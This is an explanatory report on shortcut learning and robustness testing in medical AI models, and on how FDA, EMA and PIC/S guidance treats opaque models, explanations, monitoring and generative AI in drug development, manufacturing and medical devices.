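risk score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is a real sign of disease and x₂ is a mark left by the scanner. If the two always have the same value in the available data, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give identical predictions. On a new scanner that leaves no mark, x₂ is always 0. The model with weights (1, 0) still works, and the one with weights (0, 1) gives every patient a score of zero.

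D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in realistic medical models. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test of 3,712 images. The difference in sample size does not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. A similar experiment with skin images gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type varied more between networks than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

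The researchers also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The models scored similarly on the standard test. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts for different models. Two models that differed only in their random starting point mostly changed their decisions at different moments in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the standard test, so this shortcut was not needed for accuracy.

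Testing under changed conditions exposed all of these differences. The networks had the same design and training data, so good results for one network do not guarantee good results for a retrained version. A regulator would need new tests of the retrained network, even if its score on the original test had not changed.

### Small groups in a large average

A test can also include the patients for whom a model fails and still give a reassuring result. Suppose a network reads 96.1% of scans correctly for 98% of patients, but only 40% for the other 2%, who have a metal implant. Its overall accuracy is

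0.98 × 96.1% + 0.02 × 40% = 95.0%

A random test of 1,000 cases would include only about 20 patients with implants. The network would misread about 12 of their scans and 38 of the others, making 50 errors in all. Without the implant problem, it would make about 39. Such totals commonly vary by about seven through chance, so the overall result would give little warning of the problem.

Anyone who looked at the implant patients separately would notice 12 errors in 20 scans, but could still miss a milder problem. If the network were right for 17 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in this group would run from about 62% to 97%, which includes the 96.1% it achieves for everyone else. To estimate an accuracy of 85% to within five percentage points, a developer would need about 200 patients with implants. The developer could find them by testing 10,000 random cases or by deliberately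 recruiting such patients.

### Would better test data have caught these faults?

Better test data can reveal faults that the original tests missed, without anyone looking inside the model. This happened with the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested in Indiana and with the eye networks tested on images from a new camera. The new data differed from the training data in a way that mattered, and more data from the same sources would not have revealed the faults. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) similarly says that adding training data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, but that collecting less biased data can reduce them.

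Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't reveal a shortcut that also works there. A model that recognizes collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them can still do well, because hospitals everywhere use these drains. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position differed between COVID-19-positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets, so even the performance that remained in the external test may have come partly from shortcuts. With the asthma patients, the problem was that the recorded outcomes reflected intensive care. Records from more hospitals would have confirmed that these patients tend to survive, but would not have shown what would happen to them without that care.

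Developers can test for almost any shortcut they suspect, for example by leaving out the X-rays with drains, but it is hard to know what to suspect. A readable model can help, as the asthma rule did, and so can clinical knowledge or a careful look at the images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, but their study supports a narrower conclusion. The saliency maps suggested that the side markers mattered, but confirming this took an experiment, which anyone able to run the model on altered images could have done without seeing inside the model.

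## What do medicines regulators ask for?

Medicines regulators in the United States and the European Union both accept evidence from black-box models, but on different terms. The FDA concentrates on how a company built and tested the model. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks about this too, but prefers interpretable models and expects explanations for opaque ones. Both agencies have set out their expectations mainly in guidance, which is not legally binding.

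### The FDA's credibility framework

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, on models whose output supports a decision about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It excludes drug discovery and software that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as a program that helps to write an application. The agency could draw on more than 500 submissions with AI components that its drug centre had received between 2016 and 2023, according to the centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

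Under the draft, a model is credible if the evidence justifies trust in its performance for one context of use. The same model can therefore be credible for one job and not for another. The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
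5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff early, so that disagreements about the evidence come up before a company gathers it.

Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines two factors, model influence and decision consequence, and rises with either. The company rates them separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the seriousness of the harm that a wrong decision could cause, and the FDA recommends also considering how likely that harm is.

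The FDA illustrates the ratings with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. For a new trial, the company proposes a model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Those with a low predicted risk would go home after the dose. This decision would be based on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction in a place without proper treatment, so the consequence is also high, which makes the model risk high.

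Drug B is an injection that comes in vials holding several doses. The manufacturer wants to use a model to check the fill level of every vial from camera images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it. This check makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

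The Drug B example shows that a company can lower the risk rating without changing the model. The second check catches some faults more reliably than others. If a whole batch is underfilled, the sample will reveal it. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one, so the model is almost the only safeguard.

Neither rating depends on how opaque the model is. A short formula and a deep network would both be high-risk if they decided which participants on Drug A could go home. This is partly because the FDA took the concepts in the first three steps from ASME V&V40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for computer models of medical devices. ASME wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. The equations in such a simulation come from mechanics, which gives engineers some reason to trust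 them beyond the cases they have tested. A network trained on patient records lacks this support, so it may need more testing than a simulation with the same risk rating. However, the FDA borrowed only the high-level concepts and wrote the list of evidence in step 4 for machine learning.

### The evidence in step 4

The amount of evidence depends on the model risk. For some low-risk models the FDA may ask for very little, and for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more. The list has four parts:

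- **The model:** its inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters, the features it uses and how the developers selected them, and the reasons for choosing this type of model.
- **The development data:** how the developers collected, labelled and divided the data, and why the data suit the context of use.
- **The training:** the learning method and settings, the measures against overfitting (learning details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere), and the origin of any pre-trained model.
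- **The evaluation:** the source of the test data and their independence from the development data, the results with confidence intervals, the uncertainty of the predictions, and the model's limitations and possible biases.

None of these items explains an individual output. The FDA accepts that it may be hard to understand how a model arrives at its conclusions, so it asks for methodological transparency. Companies don't have to submit SHAP values or heat maps, but they can, because the FDA considers any evidence that could support a model's credibility.

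Some items on the list would help catch faults that ordinary test scores don't show. The FDA gives data from a different clinical trial or health care system as an example of independent test data. Testing on X-rays from another hospital network first revealed that the pneumonia model relied on hospital differences. Companies should also explain why the test data suit the context of use. If a person will work with the model, companies should test the two together.

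Confounding by treatment would be harder to catch. In the earlier trials of Drug A, hospital staff monitored every participant and might have treated the first signs of a reaction before it became severe. A model trained to predict severe reactions would then underestimate the danger of going home, much as the pneumonia models underestimated the danger to patients with asthma. Data from another trial with the same monitoring would contain the same error. A reviewer could find the error from a good description of the data, without an explanation of the model's outputs, but would have to think to ask what the staff did.

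The request for confidence intervals is important when the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose the test data for Drug A include 20 participants who had the reaction, and the model rated all 20 as high-risk. Its measured sensitivity, the share of such participants it detects, is 100%. But the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 83%, so one in six of the people who will have the reaction could be sent home. To raise the lower limit to 95%, the test data would need to include about 72 such participants, and the model would have to detect them all. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models but gives no figures, so the company and the reviewers have to agree on an acceptable limit.

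### When credibility falls short

After carrying out the plan, the company writes a credibility assessment report. It either submits the report or keeps it ready for an inspection, depending on what it has arranged with the agency. If the company or the FDA finds that the model is not credible enough for its level of risk, the draft offers five options:

- Add other types of evidence, which reduces the model's influence.
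- Test the model more rigorously, or add development data.
- Introduce controls that reduce the risk.
- Change the modelling approach.
- Reject or revise the context of use.

For Drug A, the company might let participants go home only if a blood test some hours after the dose was also normal. Or it might keep everyone in hospital and use the model to decide who needs the closest observation. Replacing a network with an interpretable model would count as a change of approach, though the FDA doesn't specifically recommend it. Under the framework, the main ways to address doubts about an opaque model are to gather more evidence or to let less depend on its output.

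### Europe's preference for transparent models

The European Medicines Agency published its reflection paper four months before the FDA's draft. The agency also adjusts its demands to the risk, and it distinguishes between risk to patients and impact on the regulatory decision. For example, a model that selects doses in a small early trial could put patients at high risk without having a high impact on the regulatory decision.

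Unlike the FDA, the agency says it prefers transparent models, by which it means interpretable ones. Its reasons are procedural fairness, accountability and the prevention of bias. Developers may use a black box if they can substantiate that transparent models show unsatisfactory performance or robustness. Taken literally, this requires more than showing that transparent models are less accurate. In the Tox21 comparison, linear regression on recognisable structural features had an AUC about 0.05 below that of the best opaque methods. If the regression is accurate enough for the purpose, the developer cannot justify an opaque model, even a more accurate one. But the agency does not define "unsatisfactory", and a developer could argue that any avoidable error about toxicity is unsatisfactory.

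Developers who do use a black box have to supply a general rationale, much the same documentation that the FDA wants, and a plan for monitoring the model and managing the risks that come from its opacity. They should also use explanation methods "whenever possible". The agency names SHAP and LIME, and wants such analyses both for the model as a whole and for individual outputs during use. For models that read images, it recommends saliency maps or similar tools to verify that the model draws on relevant parts of the picture. Such a map helped reveal that the X-ray networks used markers at the edge of the image. The agency does not specify how to check that an explanation is faithful, or what a developer should do if the explanation looks wrong.

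Explanations do not replace testing. The European Medicines Agency wants developers to test high-risk and high-impact models prospectively, on newly collected data that represent the intended use. It mentions opaque models for late-stage clinical development in particular. Its main worry is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the developers or the model, often without anyone noticing. For example, two clinical databases may contain the same patients, or the developers may already know how earlier studies turned out. Developers cannot have trained a model on patients whose data did not exist until after it was finished. If a model fails its final test, the developers must not reuse the test data for an improved version.

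For pivotal trials, on which approval chiefly depends, the company also has to freeze the model and document it in the statistical analysis plan before anyone involved in the analysis learns which participants received the drug. If the company makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the result no longer counts as confirmatory evidence. Otherwise, a company could keep adjusting a network that measures tumours until the drug appeared to work. The agency encourages companies to publish such models in advance so that outsiders can examine them.

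The agency prefers measures of performance that remain informative when one outcome is rare, and gives the Matthews correlation coefficient as an example:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a reaction to a drug. A model detects eight of them and raises 40 false alarms, so it is right for 95.8% of the patients. A useless model that never predicts a reaction is right for 99%. The coefficient ranks the models correctly, with about 0.35 for the first and, by convention, 0 for the second.

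### Explanations in manufacturing

The strongest demand for explanations is in a draft European rule for medicine factories. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of inspectorates, consulted on a new annex to their guides to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to AI models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would probably cover a model that checks the fill level of Drug B.

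During testing, the system would have to record the features that contributed to each classification, such as the decision to reject a vial. Where applicable, the manufacturer should use SHAP, LIME or heat maps to identify these features. Section 8 of the draft requires a review of the features as part of approving the test results, to ensure that the model relies on relevant and appropriate ones.

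For Drug B, a heat map should highlight the surface of the liquid. If the manufacturer photographed all the underfilled vials on one day, under a different lamp, a network could learn to recognise the lamp's reflection in the glass and still get a perfect score on test images from the same sessions. A reviewer who saw the reflection highlighted on vial after vial would have good reason to withhold approval. The FDA's draft includes no such review, and the EMA's reflection paper does not make approval depend on one. However, PIC/S would require these records only for the test, while the reflection paper also recommends explanations during use.

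Annex 22 also sets strict requirements for the test. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must first find out how reliable its present inspection is. The test data must cover all relevant subgroups, such as different types of defect, with enough examples of each for adequate statistical confidence. In general, the final test must not include vials that the developers used in training, even in new photographs. Staff who have seen the test data may not train the model, unless this is unavoidable and they work alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

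The system should log the model's confidence in each classification where applicable. If the confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided", and a person could then inspect the vial. This protects against some errors, but a network that has learned a shortcut, such as recognising the lamp, may be highly confident when it is wrong.

### The bar on generative models

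The PIC/S draft limits critical uses to models that are static and deterministic. A static model does not change during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Large language models usually pick each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. The draft bars generative AI, including these models, from critical uses. Manufacturers could use it for other tasks if qualified staff made sure the output was suitable.

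The draft excludes language models because their output varies, not because they are hard to interpret. It allows deep networks that inspect vials, which can be just as hard to interpret. The exclusion covers all language models, even though a user can remove much of the variation by setting a model to choose the most probable word every time.

Industry objected to the approach. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering argued in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* that the draft sorts uses into two classes, whereas international guidance on quality risk management calls for a genuinely risk-based approach. EMA's notes on a February meeting record that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that industry associations wanted the option of using language models even in critical applications, under a robust risk-based framework (EMA, 2026).

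The EMA reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to its page on the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in manufacturing. The agency asked experts how reliably guardrails, meaning mechanisms that block or flag bad output, can catch invented data and wrong recommendations. It also asked what evidence would prove that guardrails work, and whether they would keep working when the underlying model changed. Finally, it asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

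The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry association for each of the six topics. These speakers know the production lines well, but they represent companies that want the ban lifted. The EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and its drafting group planned to review the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that removing the ban would not be enough to allow language models into critical uses. Other requirements in the draft would still be hard to meet. A manufacturer cannot prove that its test data are independent of the training data if it doesn't know what the training data were. A language model's explanation of its own reasons is a rationale produced after the fact, and the probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether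 a statement is true. The requirements for explanations and confidence scores were evidently written with classifiers in mind.

### Drift and changes during use

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. The usual cause is data drift, in which new inputs start to differ from the training data. A factory might switch to vials made of slightly darker glass, for instance. Drift is a smaller problem in a completed trial, where the model analyses one fixed set of data, than in manufacturing, where it may run for years.

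The FDA recommends monitoring models continuously, with oversight that matches the model risk. A manufacturer should plan which performance measures to track, how often to check them and which results would trigger a new test. It should keep the full plan in its quality system and, for any model specific to a product or process, include a summary in the marketing application. After a significant change, it may have to repeat parts of the credibility assessment and report the change to the agency. It can also agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make without submitting them first.

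The European texts give more practical detail. The European Medicines Agency suggests regularly taking a sample of cases for people to classify by hand. It says developers should set thresholds for acceptable performance and decide beforehand how to suspend or withdraw a failing model. For high-risk uses, they should re-evaluate the model after any non-trivial change to the supporting hardware or software. Under Annex 22, a manufacturer would monitor the inputs as well as the model's performance. Measuring performance requires the right answers, which someone has to obtain, perhaps by measuring the contents of the vials. Checking whether the images have become darker doesn't require those answers, so it can give an earlier warning.

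The agencies differ most over models that keep learning during use. The FDA's draft allows "self-evolving" models in manufacturing if the company anticipates, identifies and evaluates the changes. PIC/S would exclude them from critical uses. The reflection paper rules out continued learning in pivotal trials but may permit it in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects after approval, where a model that sorts incoming reports could improve as they accumulate. The company would remain responsible for validating and monitoring the model. The stricter position has a clear advantage for opaque models, because each update may require a new test.

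### Common principles and the status of the texts

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026), a set of ten short statements. These include the ideas that the agencies already shared, such as a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, and scheduled monitoring for problems like data drift. Developers should consider "interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance", but the principles do not rank these or require any of them. Developers should also give users and patients plain information about a model's performance, limitations and "interpretability or explainability".

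This wording is compatible with the European preference for transparent models, which the American regulator does not share. It also hides the fact that the two agencies define these terms differently. According to the EMA, the agencies are now working on a joint glossary, which would make the principles easier to apply.

The principles and the reflection paper are final, but neither is binding. The FDA's guidance is still a draft. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who was the drug centre's contact for the draft when it came out, told Bilodeau in July 2026 that it was unclear who was leading the FDA's agency-wide work on AI. That month, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the drug centre also intended to issue guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

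A final version of the 2025 guidance would probably call AI "super intelligence", the term the FDA adopted for new documents on 16 November 2026. FDA (2026) confirms that earlier documents stand as written and that the change creates no new requirements for companies.

In February, the EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026. On 19 October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from a software company, still described it as a consultation draft. Until it takes effect, manufacturers must follow the general rules for computerised systems. Regulators can act against misuse without AI-specific rules. Scilife, another software company, reports that an FDA warning letter of April 2026 had a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI in manufacturing.

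The EMA plans further guidance, with separate texts on AI in clinical development and in pharmacovigilance. The proposed EU Biotech Act would legally require it to produce guidance for most stages of a medicine's life. Industry has asked for templates and worked examples, but regulators warned at the February meeting that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context.

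For now, a company that wants to use the same opaque model in both the EU and the US would do well to prepare the comparison with transparent models and the explanations that the EMA expects, even though the FDA's draft requires neither.

| | US draft guidance | EU reflection paper | Draft Annex 22 | Joint principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status, December 2026** | Draft since January 2025 | Final since September 2024 | Draft since July 2025; final version expected | Final since January 2026 |
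| **Scope** | Evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | The whole life of a medicine | Critical uses in manufacturing | Evidence throughout a drug's life |
| **Opaque models** | No stated preference | Acceptable if transparent models are unsatisfactory | Acceptable if static and deterministic; no generative models | Developers consider interpretability alongside performance |
| **Explanations** | Not on the list of evidence | Whenever possible, including for individual outputs | Recorded during testing and reviewed before approval of the results | Plain information for users and patients |
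| **Testing** | Independent data and confidence intervals; stricter criteria for higher risk | Prospective tests for high-risk or high-impact models | Independent data; at least as good as the process replaced | In proportion to risk, including how people use the model |
| **During use** | Monitoring in proportion to risk; continued learning possible | Monitoring with thresholds; no continued learning in pivotal trials | Monitoring of inputs and performance; no continued learning | Scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation |

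## What changes when the model is itself a medical device?

A company that uses a model to support a drug application can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The maker of a network that reads scans is less able to do this, because the network is the product. Device regulators judge how well the finished software performs for its intended use, meaning the task, users and patients that the manufacturer has specified.

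The United States sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, and the manufacturer does not have to explain individual outputs. Once the FDA has cleared one opaque network, a competitor can use it as the comparison for another. The FDA has authorised over 1,000 AI devices, according to agency officials cited in RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*.

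### What manufacturers disclose

In January 2025, the same month as its draft on medicines, the FDA proposed guidance for AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers would give reviewers a description of the model, the origin of the training and test data, the test results (including those for subgroups of patients) and any monitoring plan. Users would learn from the labelling that the device uses AI, what inputs it needs, what its output means, how the manufacturer tested it and where it is known to fail. This information again provides methodological transparency. In principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators also asked for information on a model's logic, but only when it is available.

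The draft drew 46 comments. RAPS reports that AdvaMed and MDMA, two associations of device manufacturers, asked for a comprehensive revision, and that AdvaMed objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach".

The public sees much less than the reviewers do. The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises, and Eric Wu and colleagues examined the summaries for 130 AI devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). For 126 devices, the summaries described only retrospective tests, which use existing data. 93 of the summaries reported no test at more than one site, although a model can lose much of its accuracy at a new hospital, as the pneumonia network did. 59 omitted the number of patients, and the median for the rest was 300. If 30 of 300 patients have the disease and the device detects 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 73% to 98%.

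A later survey, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), covered 691 devices. The summaries omitted the study design for 323 devices, the size of the training data for 368, and demographic information for 660. Only 53 reported a prospective study. Neither survey counted how many devices come with explanations of their outputs.

A hospital choosing between two products usually has to work from the public documents and whatever the seller adds. If the summary doesn't describe the training patients, the hospital can't judge whether they resemble its own. The manufacturer may still have run a test that the summary leaves out and given the FDA the result.

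### When a doctor can check the basis

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
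2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

None of the criteria concerns accuracy. Suppose two programs recommend treatments for kidney disease. One shows the laboratory results it used and the clinical guideline it followed, and the other shows only a list of drugs. The first may escape device regulation, while the second is a device even if its advice is better. The software's legal status therefore depends on a form of interpretability, and that status determines whether the FDA sees any test results before doctors start using it. When software is exempt, doctors are expected to catch the errors that a review might have found.

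This applies only to software that meets the other three criteria. A program that analyses X-rays is a device even if a doctor can easily follow how it works, so a simple rule list for reading scans would need the same kind of authorisation as a deep network. The exemption matters most for models that work on health records and text.

### How the FDA reads the rule

The FDA's current interpretation is in its final, non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The commissioner at the time presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. However, the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift.

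To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide, in plain language:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, and why they are relevant;
- the general approach (such as statistical modelling or machine learning), the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

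Much of this is methodological transparency. The guidance comes closest to interpretability where it says that understanding how the logic applied to a particular patient "will aid" the doctor. Its example is matching the patient's data to criteria in a practice guideline. But it does not require this, and developers may use other approaches if doctors can still independently review the basis for a recommendation.

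Opacity therefore doesn't automatically make software a device. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables doctors to review the basis of its recommendations. If such a program recommends an antibiotic and links to the relevant guideline, a doctor can check the advice by comparing the guideline with the patient's record, without learning how the model arrived at it.

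A network that computes a risk from 200 laboratory values is a harder case. The doctor can see from its validation results how often it is right in general, and from the list of inputs which data it used, but neither explains this patient's score. The guidance does not settle whether this information is enough.

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The table shows how small changes to a product can change its regulatory status.

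| Software for health professionals | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked treatment options for a diagnosed irregular heartbeat | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Can meet all four criteria |
| Long-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Gives a single output, but only one is clinically appropriate |
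| The same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to review the basis |
| The same long-term risk, with genetic variants of unproven relevance added | Device | The added data fail the first two criteria |
| Report with a suggested diagnosis, written from a radiologist's findings | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Gives a single output for the doctor to revise |
| The same report, with the software also analysing the image | Device | Analyses a medical image |

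An FDA graphic for the 2022 version of the guidance listed risk scores among the outputs that made software a device. Under the new policy on single outputs, a developer can offer one score without FDA review if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The fourth criterion therefore matters more, since it may be the only one that separates an unreviewed score from a regulated one.

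The FDA says little about how to test whether doctors can review the basis for a model's recommendations. Developers may need usability tests to find out, but at the town hall the FDA did not specify what these tests should show. It may ask for them if it doubts a product's regulatory status. Experiments with clinicians are a better guide than labelling to whether people detect a model's errors, but the FDA's guidance does not require any.

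### Generative AI and the two axes of risk

The FDA developed its device rules for products with a defined input and output. A generative model accepts almost any question, can answer the same one differently each time, and may change when its supplier updates it. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

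Some products are already on sale. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes a device from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The device uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, with a deterministic protocol behind the conversation. Other companies have added generative features without a review. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom did so in 2024 for its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not help developers decide which functions count as devices.

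For software functions that are devices, the FDA suggests assessing risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from providing information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high risk. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

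The grid resembles the risk matrix in the FDA's credibility framework for medicines, but the device paper gives more weight to whether the user can check the output. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a measurement may carry significant risk if users cannot tell whether it is correct, even if it doesn't direct anyone to act. The same answer may be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA connects this point with the independent-review criterion for decision support. Under that criterion, a doctor's ability to check the software can remove it from regulation, while in the discussion paper the ability to check would affect how much evidence a regulated product needs.

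### Testing a device like a doctor

Nobody can test every conversation a patient might have with a chatbot. The FDA compares the problem to licensing doctors, who qualify without having faced every case they may later see. It is considering a "competency-based" assessment with two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Both would examine the product as patients or doctors will use it, because its prompts, data sources and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves.

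Benchmarking would use standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical proficiency, including knowledge, calculation and communication. Two cover whether the model still performs well when users rephrase a question or belong to different groups, and one applies only to agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps. Missing an emergency and sending every patient to hospital would both count as failures.

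Clinical confirmation could take five forms, from a test on existing patient data to a prospective study. One is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real clinic but its outputs do not affect care. In another, trained actors play patients. Low-risk products might not need a prospective study.

None of the ten elements requires an account of how the model produced an answer. Calibration tests come nearest, since they check whether the device is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because examiners know from long experience which other abilities usually accompany a passing grade in a human candidate but have much less reason to assume this about a network. Models with equal scores on a standard test can behave differently under new conditions. The element on rephrased questions and repeated runs addresses part of this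 problem. A model may also have seen a public benchmark during training, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) sees little new in the two parts, which she says are essentially what device regulation already calls verification and validation. Manufacturers normally start by writing design requirements and derive their acceptance criteria from them, but she notes that the paper does not discuss how to write these requirements for a product with open-ended outputs.

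### Monitoring and confidential model files

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, look for gradual declines in performance, and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Innolitics, which proposed such a trade to the FDA in 2024, argues that monitoring can catch failures that no premarket study would predict. Lenz notes that the agency has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

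Monitoring works poorly for rare errors, so the case for it is weaker when errors are rare and severe than when they are frequent and mild. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations, a review of 300 random conversations has a 26% chance of including an example. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance, and by then other patients may have followed the advice.

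Many manufacturers build on another company's foundation model and do not know what data it was trained on. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite with permission. The file might cover the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares it to the files that gel capsule makers submit so that drug companies can use the capsules without learning how they are made.

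Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The file would let the FDA see more of the model, but the model would be just as complex, and the device maker might still not see the file's contents. The FDA recognises that model developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

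### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict on issues such as who should be responsible for checking the software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to answer for its safety and performance, because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate it. That position is hard to reconcile with any approach that treats a doctor's review as the main safeguard.

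Business groups are more concerned about the burden on manufacturers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two reviewers might place the same product differently. It fears that small differences in placement could greatly change a company's obligations, and that companies would design products around the boundaries. The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, arguing that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

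The Chamber also rejects general claims of "competency" and wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. This objection is sound if a good overall score could hide a dangerous weakness in one task. However, task-by-task testing covers only the tasks someone has thought to define, and chatbot users will ask about others.

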